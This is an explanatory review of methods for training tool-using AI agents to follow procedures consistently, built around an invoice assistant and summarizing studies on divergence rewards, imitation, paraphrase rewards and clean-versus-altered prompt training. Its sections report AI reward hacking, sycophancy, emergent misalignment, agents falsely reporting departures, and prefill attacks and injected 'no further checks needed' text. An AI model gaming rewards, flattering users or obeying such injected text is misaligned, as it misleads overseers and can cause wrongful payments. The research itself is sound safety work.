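Better recovery from mistakes makes success more consistent, but it can make the steps less consistent, since a run with a mistake and a repair differs from a run with neither. Recovery also works only if the assistant has enough time and can undo the mistake. When few turns were allowed, the trained model's advantage shrank and sometimes reversed. An assistant can search again if it used the wrong invoice number, but it may not be able to get back money it sent to the wrong account. Zhu and colleagues raise the same concern about financial operations.

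They also found that training made the model's own successful runs far more probable than before. This doesn't quite show that the model follows a fixed routine. Text that a model produces is, on average, more probable under that model than under a different one, and the measure included the model's written reasoning as well as its actions. Training could also make many different successful routes more probable at once.

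Rewarding each good step could prevent some mistakes. In the grid game, where a program can calculate the value of every move, such rewards made performance much steadier when turns were limited. On a test of tool use where steps had no exact score, methods that tried to score them anyway did about as well as ordinary training. An invoice assistant falls between these cases, because software can check whether it searched before drafting but not whether every judgement was sensible.

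### Comparing one run with another

To deliberately make the steps an assistant takes more repeatable, developers need a training signal that depends on those steps. They have tried several signals, but most apply only to the assistant's answers.

| Method | What training compares | What it can make more alike |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive semantic divergence | Actions in two runs of the same task | Steps and answers |
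| Imitation | The model's output with an approved example | Steps and answers, if the example includes tool calls |
| Group-similarity reward | Answers to different wordings of a question | Answers |
| Entropy-gap reward | A statistic of two answers | That statistic |
| Training on clean and altered prompts | Responses, or the model's internal numbers, with and without added text | Mostly answers, in the tests so far |

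Recursive semantic divergence, which Abichandani and colleagues developed at the software company SAP, is the most direct attempt to train for similar steps. It needs no correct answers and works as follows:

1. The agent does each training task several times from the same starting point. The researchers collected 30 runs of each of 13 airline service tasks from τ²-bench, and 8 runs of each of 29 general tasks from another test, ToolSandbox.
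2. A language model compares two runs action by action. It scores a pair of actions 0 if they are equivalent, 1 if they contradict each other and 0.5 if the relation is unclear.
3. The software adds up the scores and counts later differences less. With d₀ for the first pair of actions, d₁ for the next and so on, the total is d₀ + 0.8d₁ + 0.8²d₂ + …
4. A small neural network learns to predict this total from the conversation so far. Its target is the observed disagreement over the next three steps plus its own prediction for the steps after that.
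5. The agent trains with GRPO, and its reward is higher when the network predicts less divergence.

The network makes the method practical. Without it, the software would have to restart the agent many times from every point in every run to measure how much the runs diverge.

Suppose one run of the invoice task searches, matches and drafts, while another matches, searches and drafts. Compared by position, the first two pairs of actions disagree and the third agrees, giving a total of 1 + 0.8 + 0 = 1.8. If the runs differed only in their fifth action, the total would be 0.8⁴, or 0.41. The measure therefore penalises a harmless early swap more than a missing check late in the run. The language model that scored the actions also counted every sampled pair of calls to different tools as a contradiction, whether or not the difference mattered.

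Abichandani and colleagues prove that a low score limits disagreement. If the score's exact value at some point in a run is 0.1, two independent next actions contradict each other at most 10 percent of the time, and at least 80 percent of the probability falls on one group of equivalent actions. The trained network only approximates this value, so the guarantee doesn't fully hold in practice.

### What the divergence reward achieved

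The researchers first trained two small Qwen-2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters. They measured how far each run progressed through its task, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the average progress and its coefficient of variation.

| Test and model size | Variation in progress | Average progress |
|---|---|---|
| ToolSandbox, 3 billion | 0.86 → 0.43 | 0.29 → 0.36 |
| ToolSandbox, 7 billion | 0.36 → 0.27 | 0.56 → 0.56 |
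| τ²-bench, 3 billion | 1.25 → 0.92 | 0.24 → 0.33 |
| τ²-bench, 7 billion | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.31 → 0.35 |

With two newer Qwen-3.5 models, variation in progress fell by 10 to 21 percent in three of four settings and hardly changed in the fourth. Average progress rose in all eight settings, even though the reward contained no information about progress.

This coefficient divides the spread by the mean, so it makes some of these results look better than they are. Multiplying the table's two columns gives a rough estimate of the spread. For the 3-billion-parameter model on τ²-bench, the spread is about 0.30 both before and after training, so the improvement seems to come entirely from the higher average. On ToolSandbox, the same model's spread did fall, from about 0.25 to 0.16.

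The larger model's result on τ²-bench shows how the method can go wrong. Abichandani and colleagues traced the increased variation to one task, where average progress fell from 0.375 to 0.125. These figures fit an agent that completed the task in 3 of 8 runs before training and 1 of 8 afterwards, and so became more consistent at it by failing more often.

Variation in progress is also a poor measure of whether two runs took the same steps. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the researchers measured disagreement between actions directly. On ToolSandbox, it fell by 53 percent, from 0.672 to 0.317. On τ²-bench, it went from 0.873 to 0.875, so training had no visible effect on the behaviour it targeted. The researchers point out that small early differences in the airline tasks lead to very different runs, which may be harder to align.

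These results come from only eight test tasks per benchmark, each run eight times, and the headline comparisons use even fewer tasks. One sign of this is that pass^3 is sometimes higher than the single-run success rate. For the untrained 3-billion-parameter model on ToolSandbox, the paper gives 20.0 percent for pass^3 and 14.1 percent for a single run. Both figures can't come from the same tasks, because three successes in a row can't be more likely than one.

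The pass^3 and single-run figures cover different tasks. The researchers calculated pass^3 only for tasks on which every model they compared made some progress, whereas the single-run success rate of 14.1 percent matches 9 successes in all 64 runs. A pass^3 of 20.0 percent would fit five remaining tasks, one of which the model completed all eight times. Over all eight tasks, pass^3 would be 12.5 percent, which is consistent with the single-run rate because pass^3 can't exceed it. After training, pass^3 was 21.4 percent and single-run success was 18.8 percent, which fits 12 successes, three more than before, all on the same task. The researchers filtered tasks similarly for the variation figures, so the halving on ToolSandbox probably also comes from about five tasks.

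Adding a reward for progress to the divergence reward made the 7-billion-parameter model less consistent on ToolSandbox and slightly lowered its progress. Abichandani and colleagues suspect that the progress reward was too sparse, because an agent often makes most of its progress in the last few turns and gets almost no reward for earlier steps. Rewarding each required check might avoid this problem, since the invoice assistant would earn some reward every time it searched before drafting.

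### Imitating approved runs

Supervised fine-tuning is a simpler way to teach a procedure than rewarding success. The model learns to predict each next token in recorded examples. If those examples include tool calls, and every approved run searches by invoice number, the model becomes more likely to search that way. This training directly favours one successful procedure over another, which a reward for success does not.

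Training on examples makes an assistant more repeatable only if the examples agree with each other, because the model also learns their variation. If 70 percent of the runs a bookkeeper approved search by invoice number and 30 percent by supplier, the model will learn roughly the same split, and two of its runs will make the same choice only about 58 percent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). The bookkeeper may have approved both kinds because both led to correct payments. Before training, someone should choose one method for cases where either would do.

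Abichandani and colleagues compared training a model to imitate expert runs with their own method, which uses a divergence reward. On τ²-bench, imitation cut the 7-billion-parameter model's direct disagreement by 8.3 percent, more than any other method they tried. It also raised the success rate of a single run from about 11 to 25 percent. On ToolSandbox, imitation cut disagreement by only 1.1 percent, far less than the divergence reward did.

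Training a model to imitate reference answers can also make its answers worse. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) trained a model on reference answers to reworded questions. On one set of open-ended questions, the answers had more words in common after training, but the proportion that another model judged correct fell from 61 to 22 percent. On a set of short questions that required several facts, however, the proportion of exactly correct answers rose from 8 to 22 percent. The researchers blame the poor results on training a model towards one fixed answer when many would be acceptable.

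A model trained only on clean runs may fail to recover from a mistake, because its training records contain none. For the invoices, a developer could use imitation to teach the usual route, then reinforcement learning to teach recovery, with a penalty for skipping required checks. Zhu and colleagues didn't test this combination, but their work suggests why the two methods could complement each other.

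### Rewarding similar answers to reworded questions

The same 2025 study on group similarity, by researchers at the bank Capital One and the University of Maryland, also developed a reward for giving the same information however a user phrases a question. The system searches a collection of documents and then answers. For each training question, a language model writes six paraphrases, and the system answers each one four times. Each answer earns its average similarity to the answers for the other paraphrases:

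reward = sum of similarities to answers for the other paraphrases / number of those answers

There are 20 such answers, and comparing them all is slow, so the researchers compare each answer with three of them, picked at random. They measure similarity by shared words or pairs of words, which is crude but takes little compute.

Suppose three versions of a question about payment terms get the answers "14 days", "14 days" and "30 days". If only identical answers count as similar, the rewards are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so training will favour "14 days". These rewards don't measure whether an answer matches the contract, so the researchers added a reward for accuracy where correct answers were available.

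After training with both rewards, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave the same information across paraphrases of trivia questions 91.3 percent of the time, up from 77.8 percent, as judged by another model. Exactly correct answers rose from 56 to 77 percent. On two sets of open-ended questions, training with the similarity reward alone raised agreement from 62.8 to 72.7 percent and from 53.2 to 59.3 percent. Judged accuracy rose by 4 points on the first set and fell by 2 on the second.

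In a test with a smaller model, answers to trivia questions agreed 75.0 percent of the time after training with a reward for accuracy alone, and 79.0 percent after training with a reward for similarity alone. Training with both rewards produced 81.8 percent agreement and higher accuracy than either reward alone.

This method does not change the retrieval procedure. Before training, two paraphrases of a trivia question had only about a third of their retrieved documents in common, and training changed only the part of the system that writes the answer. The system learned to give the same answer from different evidence. This helps customers, who should all hear the same policy, but someone checking where an answer came from may find different sources each time.

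*Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta, 2025) uses a weaker training signal. The study paired questions that differ only in the user's gender, such as the same request for career advice from a man and from a woman. The model received a reward when its two answers had similar entropy, which here measures how varied the symbols in a text are. It received an extra reward for high entropy, which was meant to encourage informative answers.

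Entropy depends on how often each symbol occurs, not on what the text means. "Pay invoice 12, not 15" and "Pay invoice 15, not 12" have the same entropy, so an assistant could give opposite instructions and still score as perfectly consistent. The results are also weak. For job advice, average entropy was 4.56 for men and 4.62 for women before training, and 4.56 for both afterwards. But neither this initial gap nor the one for investment advice was statistically significant (p = 0.07 and 0.16), so training may have removed a difference that was partly chance.

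### Training on clean and altered prompts

Another group of methods teaches a model to ignore text that shouldn't affect its response. The developer adds something irrelevant or misleading to an ordinary prompt, such as "I think the answer is B", then trains the model to respond as it would to the clean prompt. The model's own response to the clean prompt serves as the target, so nobody has to write correct answers.

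Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, describe two earlier versions. Chua and colleagues (2024) train on the text of the clean response. Irpan and colleagues (2025) instead compare the internal numbers that the model passes from layer to layer, and reduce the squared difference between the clean and altered versions. Gautam and colleagues add two more internal targets, one of which is how strongly the model attends to each earlier word. In each case, training minimises

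average of d(response to one version, response to another version)

where d measures the difference and "response" can mean either text or internal numbers.

The choice of training target mattered a good deal. The new attention method did best on one test of whether models adopt a user's mistaken opinion, and the method of Irpan and colleagues did best on another. Only training on text worked against attacks in which someone writes the beginning of the model's reply for it, and it reduced the effect of these attacks on harmful requests to zero. Training on text also nearly eliminated distressed-sounding replies after users had rejected a model's work up to 20 times, while the three internal methods made such replies more common.

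Some of the training carried over to new situations. Models that read a series of facts about a historical figure sometimes begin to answer as that person. Gautam and colleagues used only facts about Hitler to train a model to resist this, then tested it on 44 figures, 43 of them new. Training on text stopped the model from taking on any of these identities and preserved its normal behaviour with harmless figures. One method that targeted the model's internals also stopped the role-playing but worsened its answers with harmless figures.

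For the invoices, the clean prompt could contain an ordinary invoice, and the altered prompt could contain the same invoice with "approved by the director, no further checks needed" written on it. If the response includes tool calls, the model could learn to search the ledger for both prompts. Gautam and colleagues tested answers, refusals and tone, so it is still unknown whether the method keeps a sequence of ten or twenty steps the same.

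The method also assumes that the added text is irrelevant and that the clean response was good. If the altered invoice has a new bank account, training the model to treat it like the original would teach it to pay a possible fraudster. A model that skips the search on the clean invoice will learn to skip it on the altered one too.

### Teaching consistency as a disposition

The methods so far reduce variation in particular tasks or in response to particular kinds of text. An assistant with consistency as a general trait would follow precedent even in routines that never came up in training, and would recognise when a precedent no longer applied.

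Research on moral behaviour gives some idea of whether training can produce a trait as broad as procedural consistency. For *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. Afterwards, the models almost stopped misbehaving on a test that put them in fictional dilemmas of their own. Training on documents about the company's constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs also helped. Training directly on cases resembling the test improved the test score, but separate audits didn't show the same benefit.

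Jack Lindsey of Anthropic is more cautious. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), he writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Neither source is about recurring tasks, but together they suggest that a developer should explain the reasons for consistency during training, and should not assume that an assistant which has learned one routine will follow other routines.

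### A proposal for training data

In one proposed design, which would need testing, each training case would give the assistant a written procedure with the reasons for it, records of earlier runs and a new piece of work. The developer would then make two altered copies of the case, as in the paired tests for justified departures, so that one calls for the usual procedure and the other calls for the assistant to depart from it and report the change.

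| Routine | Change to treat alike | Change that needs a reported departure |
|---|---|---|
| Matching invoices | The supplier has a longer name | The supplier has a new bank account |
| Sorting complaints | The customer writes angrily | The customer mentions an injury |
| Booking travel | The meeting is in another city | The traveller's passport expires before the trip |
| Preparing a sales report | Sales fell by half | One shop's figures are missing |

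Changing only one detail at a time makes it harder for the assistant to learn a shortcut such as "stop whenever something is new", because both copies contain something new and the assistant can tell which change matters only from the reasons in the procedure. The acceptable response could still vary from case to case. The assistant should ask before booking if a passport is about to expire, but if a shop is missing, it might deliver the report without that shop and say so.

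Training should also repeat some cases with different histories, such as past reports grouped by supplier in one and by amount in another, and reward the assistant for following its own records. If the grouping were always the same, the assistant could get the full reward by learning that format as a default, without looking at the records. Other histories should include an exception that no longer applies, such as a search skipped while the ledger was offline, so that the assistant learns not to repeat it.

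The reward would have separate parts for getting a correct result, doing the required checks on time, and following the reference procedure closely. When the assistant should depart from that procedure, this last part would apply only to the steps that the change doesn't affect. Software should compare the assistant's report with the log of its actions. Otherwise the assistant could earn a reward for convincingly describing a departure it never made, or leave out one that it did make.

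Developers need to balance routine cases and exceptions carefully in the training data. If 98 percent of training cases are routine, an assistant that never departs from the procedure will respond correctly to 98 percent of them. With equal numbers of each, it would respond correctly to only half, but training on that mix might teach an assistant to expect exceptions too often. Suppose an assistant departs from the procedure in 95 percent of cases that call for it and in 5 percent of those that don't. If only 2 percent of real invoices call for a departure, just 28 percent of its departures will be justified. A developer could train on equal numbers first and then adjust the assistant using a realistic mix.

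To test whether the assistant has learned a general disposition to be consistent, rather than memorised four routines, the developer should leave one kind of work out of training. The assistant could train on invoices, complaints and travel, then receive the sales reports with a procedure it has never seen. If it follows the precedent in its records and also stops for the missing shop, the training has carried over to at least one new routine. Doing well only on new invoices would show just that it has learned to process invoices.

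## Can training for consistency make bad behaviour harder to remove?

Consistency training usually needs no correct answers. This makes it easier to do, but it also means nothing in the training separates good habits from bad ones. If an assistant accepts the bookkeeper's mistakes in most runs, training it to respond the same way each time could make it accept them in every run.

In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), Africa and Mani of the UK AI Security Institute tested whether training for consistency makes bad behaviour harder to remove. They fine-tuned seven open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters to have one of four faults, producing 108 faulty models.

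- **Reward hacking:** The model gets a high score without doing the task, for example by writing code that only returns the answers a test expects.
- **Emergent misalignment:** The model learns broad bad behaviour from narrow data. In this case, models trained on risky financial advice also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions.
- **Reliance on a spurious cue:** The model rates a restaurant review as positive because it mentions "ambiance".
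- **Sycophancy:** The model agrees with the user's mistakes, here in arithmetic problems.

They then applied seven consistency methods and measured each fault again. In five of them, the model answers new prompts, a procedure selects, checks, rewrites or scores the answers, and the model trains on the result. The other two, from Chua and colleagues and Irpan and colleagues, train a model to respond to an altered prompt as it would to a clean one.

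The table gives average changes in percentage points for models of 7 to 20 billion parameters. The last column also includes the 70-billion-parameter models.

| Fault | Average rate before | Five answer-based methods | Irpan and colleagues' method | Chua and colleagues' method | Experiments in which the fault fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 76% | −9.1 | −55.2 | −48.5 | 63% |
| Emergent misalignment | 18% | −1.8 | −17.2 | −17.5 | 72% |
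| Spurious cue | 40% | −0.3 | +9.5 | −13.2 | 50% |
| Sycophancy | 78% | +4.2 | +18.8 | +10.0 | 25% |

Reward hacking and emergent misalignment usually fell, sycophancy usually didn't, and reliance on the spurious cue showed no clear pattern. Results varied widely between experiments. The best of the five answer-based methods cut reward hacking by 27.7 points on average, with a standard deviation of 28.6.

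Almost all of the average rise in sycophancy comes from one model, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. The five methods raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in that model but lowered it by 0.2 points in the version trained to follow instructions. The average rise over five models was only about 4 points. The last column also counts only falls, so it doesn't distinguish a model that got worse from one that already agreed with every wrong answer and couldn't get worse.

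Reward hacking may have fallen so much because the models lost most of their abilities and became too weak to cheat. In one of the paper's tables, models trained with Irpan and colleagues' method score 28 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25 percent, and those trained with Chua and colleagues' method score 26 percent. Models trained with the other five methods score about 52 percent in the same table, but another table implies that they average about 33 percent, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

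Irpan and colleagues found that their method reduces sycophancy in ordinary models, whose answers to clean prompts were usually sound. Africa and Mani used the method on models that were already sycophantic, so the clean-prompt answers used as training targets were often sycophantic too. The method can therefore reduce a fault or spread it, depending on how the model behaves before training.

### Keeping the best-scoring answer

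Several of the methods generate a few answers to each prompt, score them and train the model on the highest-scoring one. Africa and Mani prove that this raises the share of faulty answers in the training data if higher-scoring answers are more often faulty, and lowers it if they are less often faulty.

- If faulty answers always score higher, the kept answer is faulty unless all three are sound. The probability is 1 − 0.7³, or 66 percent.
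- If faulty answers always score lower, the kept answer is faulty only when all three are. The probability is 0.3³, or 3 percent.
- If the score has nothing to do with the fault, the share stays at 30 percent.

Choosing among more answers strengthens the effect in either direction. With eight answers instead of three, the 66 percent rises to 94 percent and the 3 percent falls below 0.01 percent.

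One of the methods scores each run by the model's own confidence. An invoice assistant that usually skips the search for earlier payments may be most confident in the runs where it skips the search. Training it on the most confident of three runs would then teach it to skip the search more often.

In the experiments, however, the scores were only weakly related to the faults. In one example, the rate of reward hacking ranged only from 47 to 56 percent across groups of answers with different scores. If the rate changes evenly with the score's rank, keeping the best-scoring of three answers changes the share of faulty training answers by about 2.5 points, which is too little to explain the larger effects.

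### Training on the model's own answers

Africa and Mani therefore think most of the effect comes from training a model on its own answers, regardless of which answers the method keeps. As a group, these answers can differ from what the model usually writes, for example in style, and training moves the model towards them.

To test this, the researchers had models write a single answer to each prompt, always taking the most likely next token, and then trained the models on those answers without any selection. Reward hacking fell in 70 percent of these experiments, by 7.1 points on average. Three of the five answer-based methods reduced it less often. In another test, a method in which the model scores its own answers reduced reward hacking most with only one answer per prompt, and not at all when the model chose among eight.

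Selection may still explain part of the rise in sycophancy. Without selection, sycophancy fell by 0.7 points on average, while the five selection methods raised it by 4.1. Some of these methods also sample more randomly, which could account for part of the difference. One method avoids this problem because it takes the most likely tokens, as training without selection does, but it keeps an answer only if the model gives an equivalent one in another format. It raised sycophancy by 7.2 points more than training without selection did (p = 0.042). The evidence is weak, since this was the only such comparison to reach the usual significance threshold, but the result makes sense because an answer that flatters the user in every format would pass a check for stability.

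Africa and Mani suggest more generally that consistency training weakens faults that vary each time and strengthens those that stay the same. The sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of agreement and praise, while the reward hacks varied a good deal.

Results from the largest models complicate this explanation. At 70 billion parameters, reward hacking rose by an average of 23 points and did not fall in any of the ten experiments, although emergent misalignment fell in all of them. The researchers suspect that larger models cheat more coherently, but they ran each combination of model and method only once at this size.

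The researchers trained these faults into a model, using only about 20 examples for sycophancy, and faults that arise by accident may also respond differently. They scored answers to single requests, not procedures of ten or twenty steps. An assistant that skips the same search every week has a very stable fault, so consistency training might strengthen it, but the experiments didn't test this.

### Does the fault become harder to remove?

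Africa and Mani measured how common each fault was after consistency training, but not how much further training would be needed to remove it. The closest evidence comes from majority-vote training, in which a model answers each question many times and is rewarded for matching its most common answer.

*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tracked three small models' accuracy on individual mathematics problems during this training. Accuracy fell on 21.6 percent of the problems, while only 0.7 percent went from unsolved to solved. Once accuracy on a problem had fallen, it rarely recovered.

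Llama 3.2 3B's average score on one test rose from 43.9 to 52.1 percent, even though the researchers classed it as having got worse on 53.8 percent of problems. Qwen3-4B got worse on only 0.8 percent, because it already answered most of the problems correctly and the majority vote reinforced those answers.

In *The Race Is Decided Early!*, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of reward on multiple-choice questions. They kept training some models for 300 steps, and once an answer reached a probability of 95 percent, no other answer overtook it in any of 1,792 cases. When two answers start with similar probabilities, chance in the first few steps can decide which one wins. In one simulated example, the answer that started in second place won 30 percent of the time.

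These experiments show that a wrong habit can survive more training of the same kind. A developer who knows the right answer could reward that instead, but reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the model still produces. If the right answer has a probability of 5 percent, it appears at least once in eight attempts 34 percent of the time. At a probability of 0.1 percent, it appears only 0.8 percent of the time, so the model can rarely learn from it. Training on written examples of the right answer avoids this problem.

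He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) show in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* that developers can largely remove a strong fault. The researchers trained the open model GPT-OSS-20B to follow hints that pointed to wrong answers, and the hints misled it on 70.3 percent of the questions it otherwise got right. Training it to imitate correct answers cut the rate to 5.9 percent. Reinforcement learning that started partway through bad answers and rewarded the model for recovering cut the rate to 2.0 percent.

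The researchers then trained the corrected models further, either on the original bad examples or on unrelated reasoning problems, to see whether the fault came back. In most settings it came back least in the models corrected with recovery training, though in one setting the correction from imitation lasted longer.

He and colleagues didn't train their models for consistency first. To test the question directly, researchers could train half of a set of faulty models for consistency, give all of them the same corrective training, and compare how much of it each half needs and how often the fault returns.

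### When the usual route is blocked

Training that narrows an assistant to one way of working may limit its performance and later learning, even if the assistant has no faults. Ordinary reinforcement learning can cause this narrowing as a side effect. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, found that models that kept more variety during training performed better and could still learn in new environments afterwards. *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) describes a tool-using agent that, without an added reward for variety, settled early on a few sequences of tools and stopped improving sooner.

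*Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) explains that lost variety is hard to restore because training has to promote actions that the model now rarely takes. But *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) reports that variety can also surge while an agent trains and make low-quality runs more common.

In *Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents*, Fu, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether varied behaviour helps agents when something goes wrong. Their agents did household tasks in a text-based simulation, such as putting a spray bottle in a cabinet. On that task, an agent with ordinary training took the same route in seven of eight attempts, while an agent also rewarded for varying its route used three different routes. The researchers then chose 15 tasks that each had two solutions, and made the locations for one solution either unavailable or off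 limits.

| Training | Success normally | Success with locations unavailable | Success with locations off limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.2% | 77.9% | 77.1% |
| Rewarded for varied routes | 97.5% | 85.4% | 85.4% |

The varied agent scores 1.7 points lower than the other agent in normal conditions and 7.5 points higher when locations are unavailable. At these rates, it would succeed more often overall only if something blocked the usual route in more than about 18 percent of runs. That threshold is very uncertain because the gap in normal conditions is about two attempts in 120 and the researchers trained each agent only once. Neither agent had consistency training, so the comparison shows the benefit of adding variety to ordinary training, not the harm consistency training would do.

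An assistant with a fallback can keep working when its usual method fails, without varying its steps at random. If the search by invoice number fails, it could always search by order number next, and the bookkeeper would soon expect that too. A developer could teach this by including tool failures in the training cases and rewarding the same fallback each time.

*PlanBench-XL* (2026) found that agents replanned poorly when the test blocked their direct path, and it recommends training on such failures. The developer may have to supply hints or examples, because *Bench2Robust* (2026) reports that a model without this training usually recovers too rarely for reinforcement learning to work.

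### When people want different ideas

Suppose the bookkeeper also asks the assistant for ways to get customers to pay sooner, and it suggests one idea at a time. If it is equally likely to suggest any of five ideas, ten tries will produce an average of 4.5 different ones. If training raises the probability of one idea to 80 percent and leaves 5 percent for each of the others, the average falls to 2.6.

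*Rewarding the Rare* (2026) reports that when reinforcement learning narrows a model in this way, a single try may succeed more often while extra tries help less. Imitation can narrow a model too. *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026) found that models trained on board games often lost more variety in their moves than they had to lose to become as accurate as they did. Training on several equally good moves for each position prevented part of the loss.

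A developer could therefore limit consistency training to tasks with a reference procedure and mix in open-ended requests with several good answers. To check whether the model's answers still vary, the developer could count the distinct ideas in ten tries at the same open-ended request before and after training.

### Correct first, then train, then test again

Before anyone trains the invoice assistant for consistency, the bookkeeper should confirm that the procedure is right and that the assistant follows it for every kind of invoice. The developer should also correct stable faults such as sycophancy first, as Africa and Mani recommend. Otherwise the training may turn a frequent mistake into a permanent one. The training should reward the required checks, not just agreement between runs.

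After training, the developer should repeat the tests on the exact model the firm will use, because reward hacking fell in smaller models and rose in larger ones. The developer should also compare individual cases, as after a change of model, and the results of Lin and colleagues are another reason to do so. Some cases should include a mistake that the assistant might agree with. For example, the bookkeeper could write "I think we already checked this one for duplicates" about an invoice that nobody has checked. Other cases should include a good reason to depart from the usual procedure, such as a new bank account, or disable a tool that the assistant normally uses.

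If the assistant used to hold payments to new accounts and now drafts them, the training has made it more consistent but less safe. The developer should then go back to a copy of the model saved before the training and correct the training cases, because further training may not remove the new habit. The developer should also repeat the same tests after any later training, since a fault that seemed to be gone can return.
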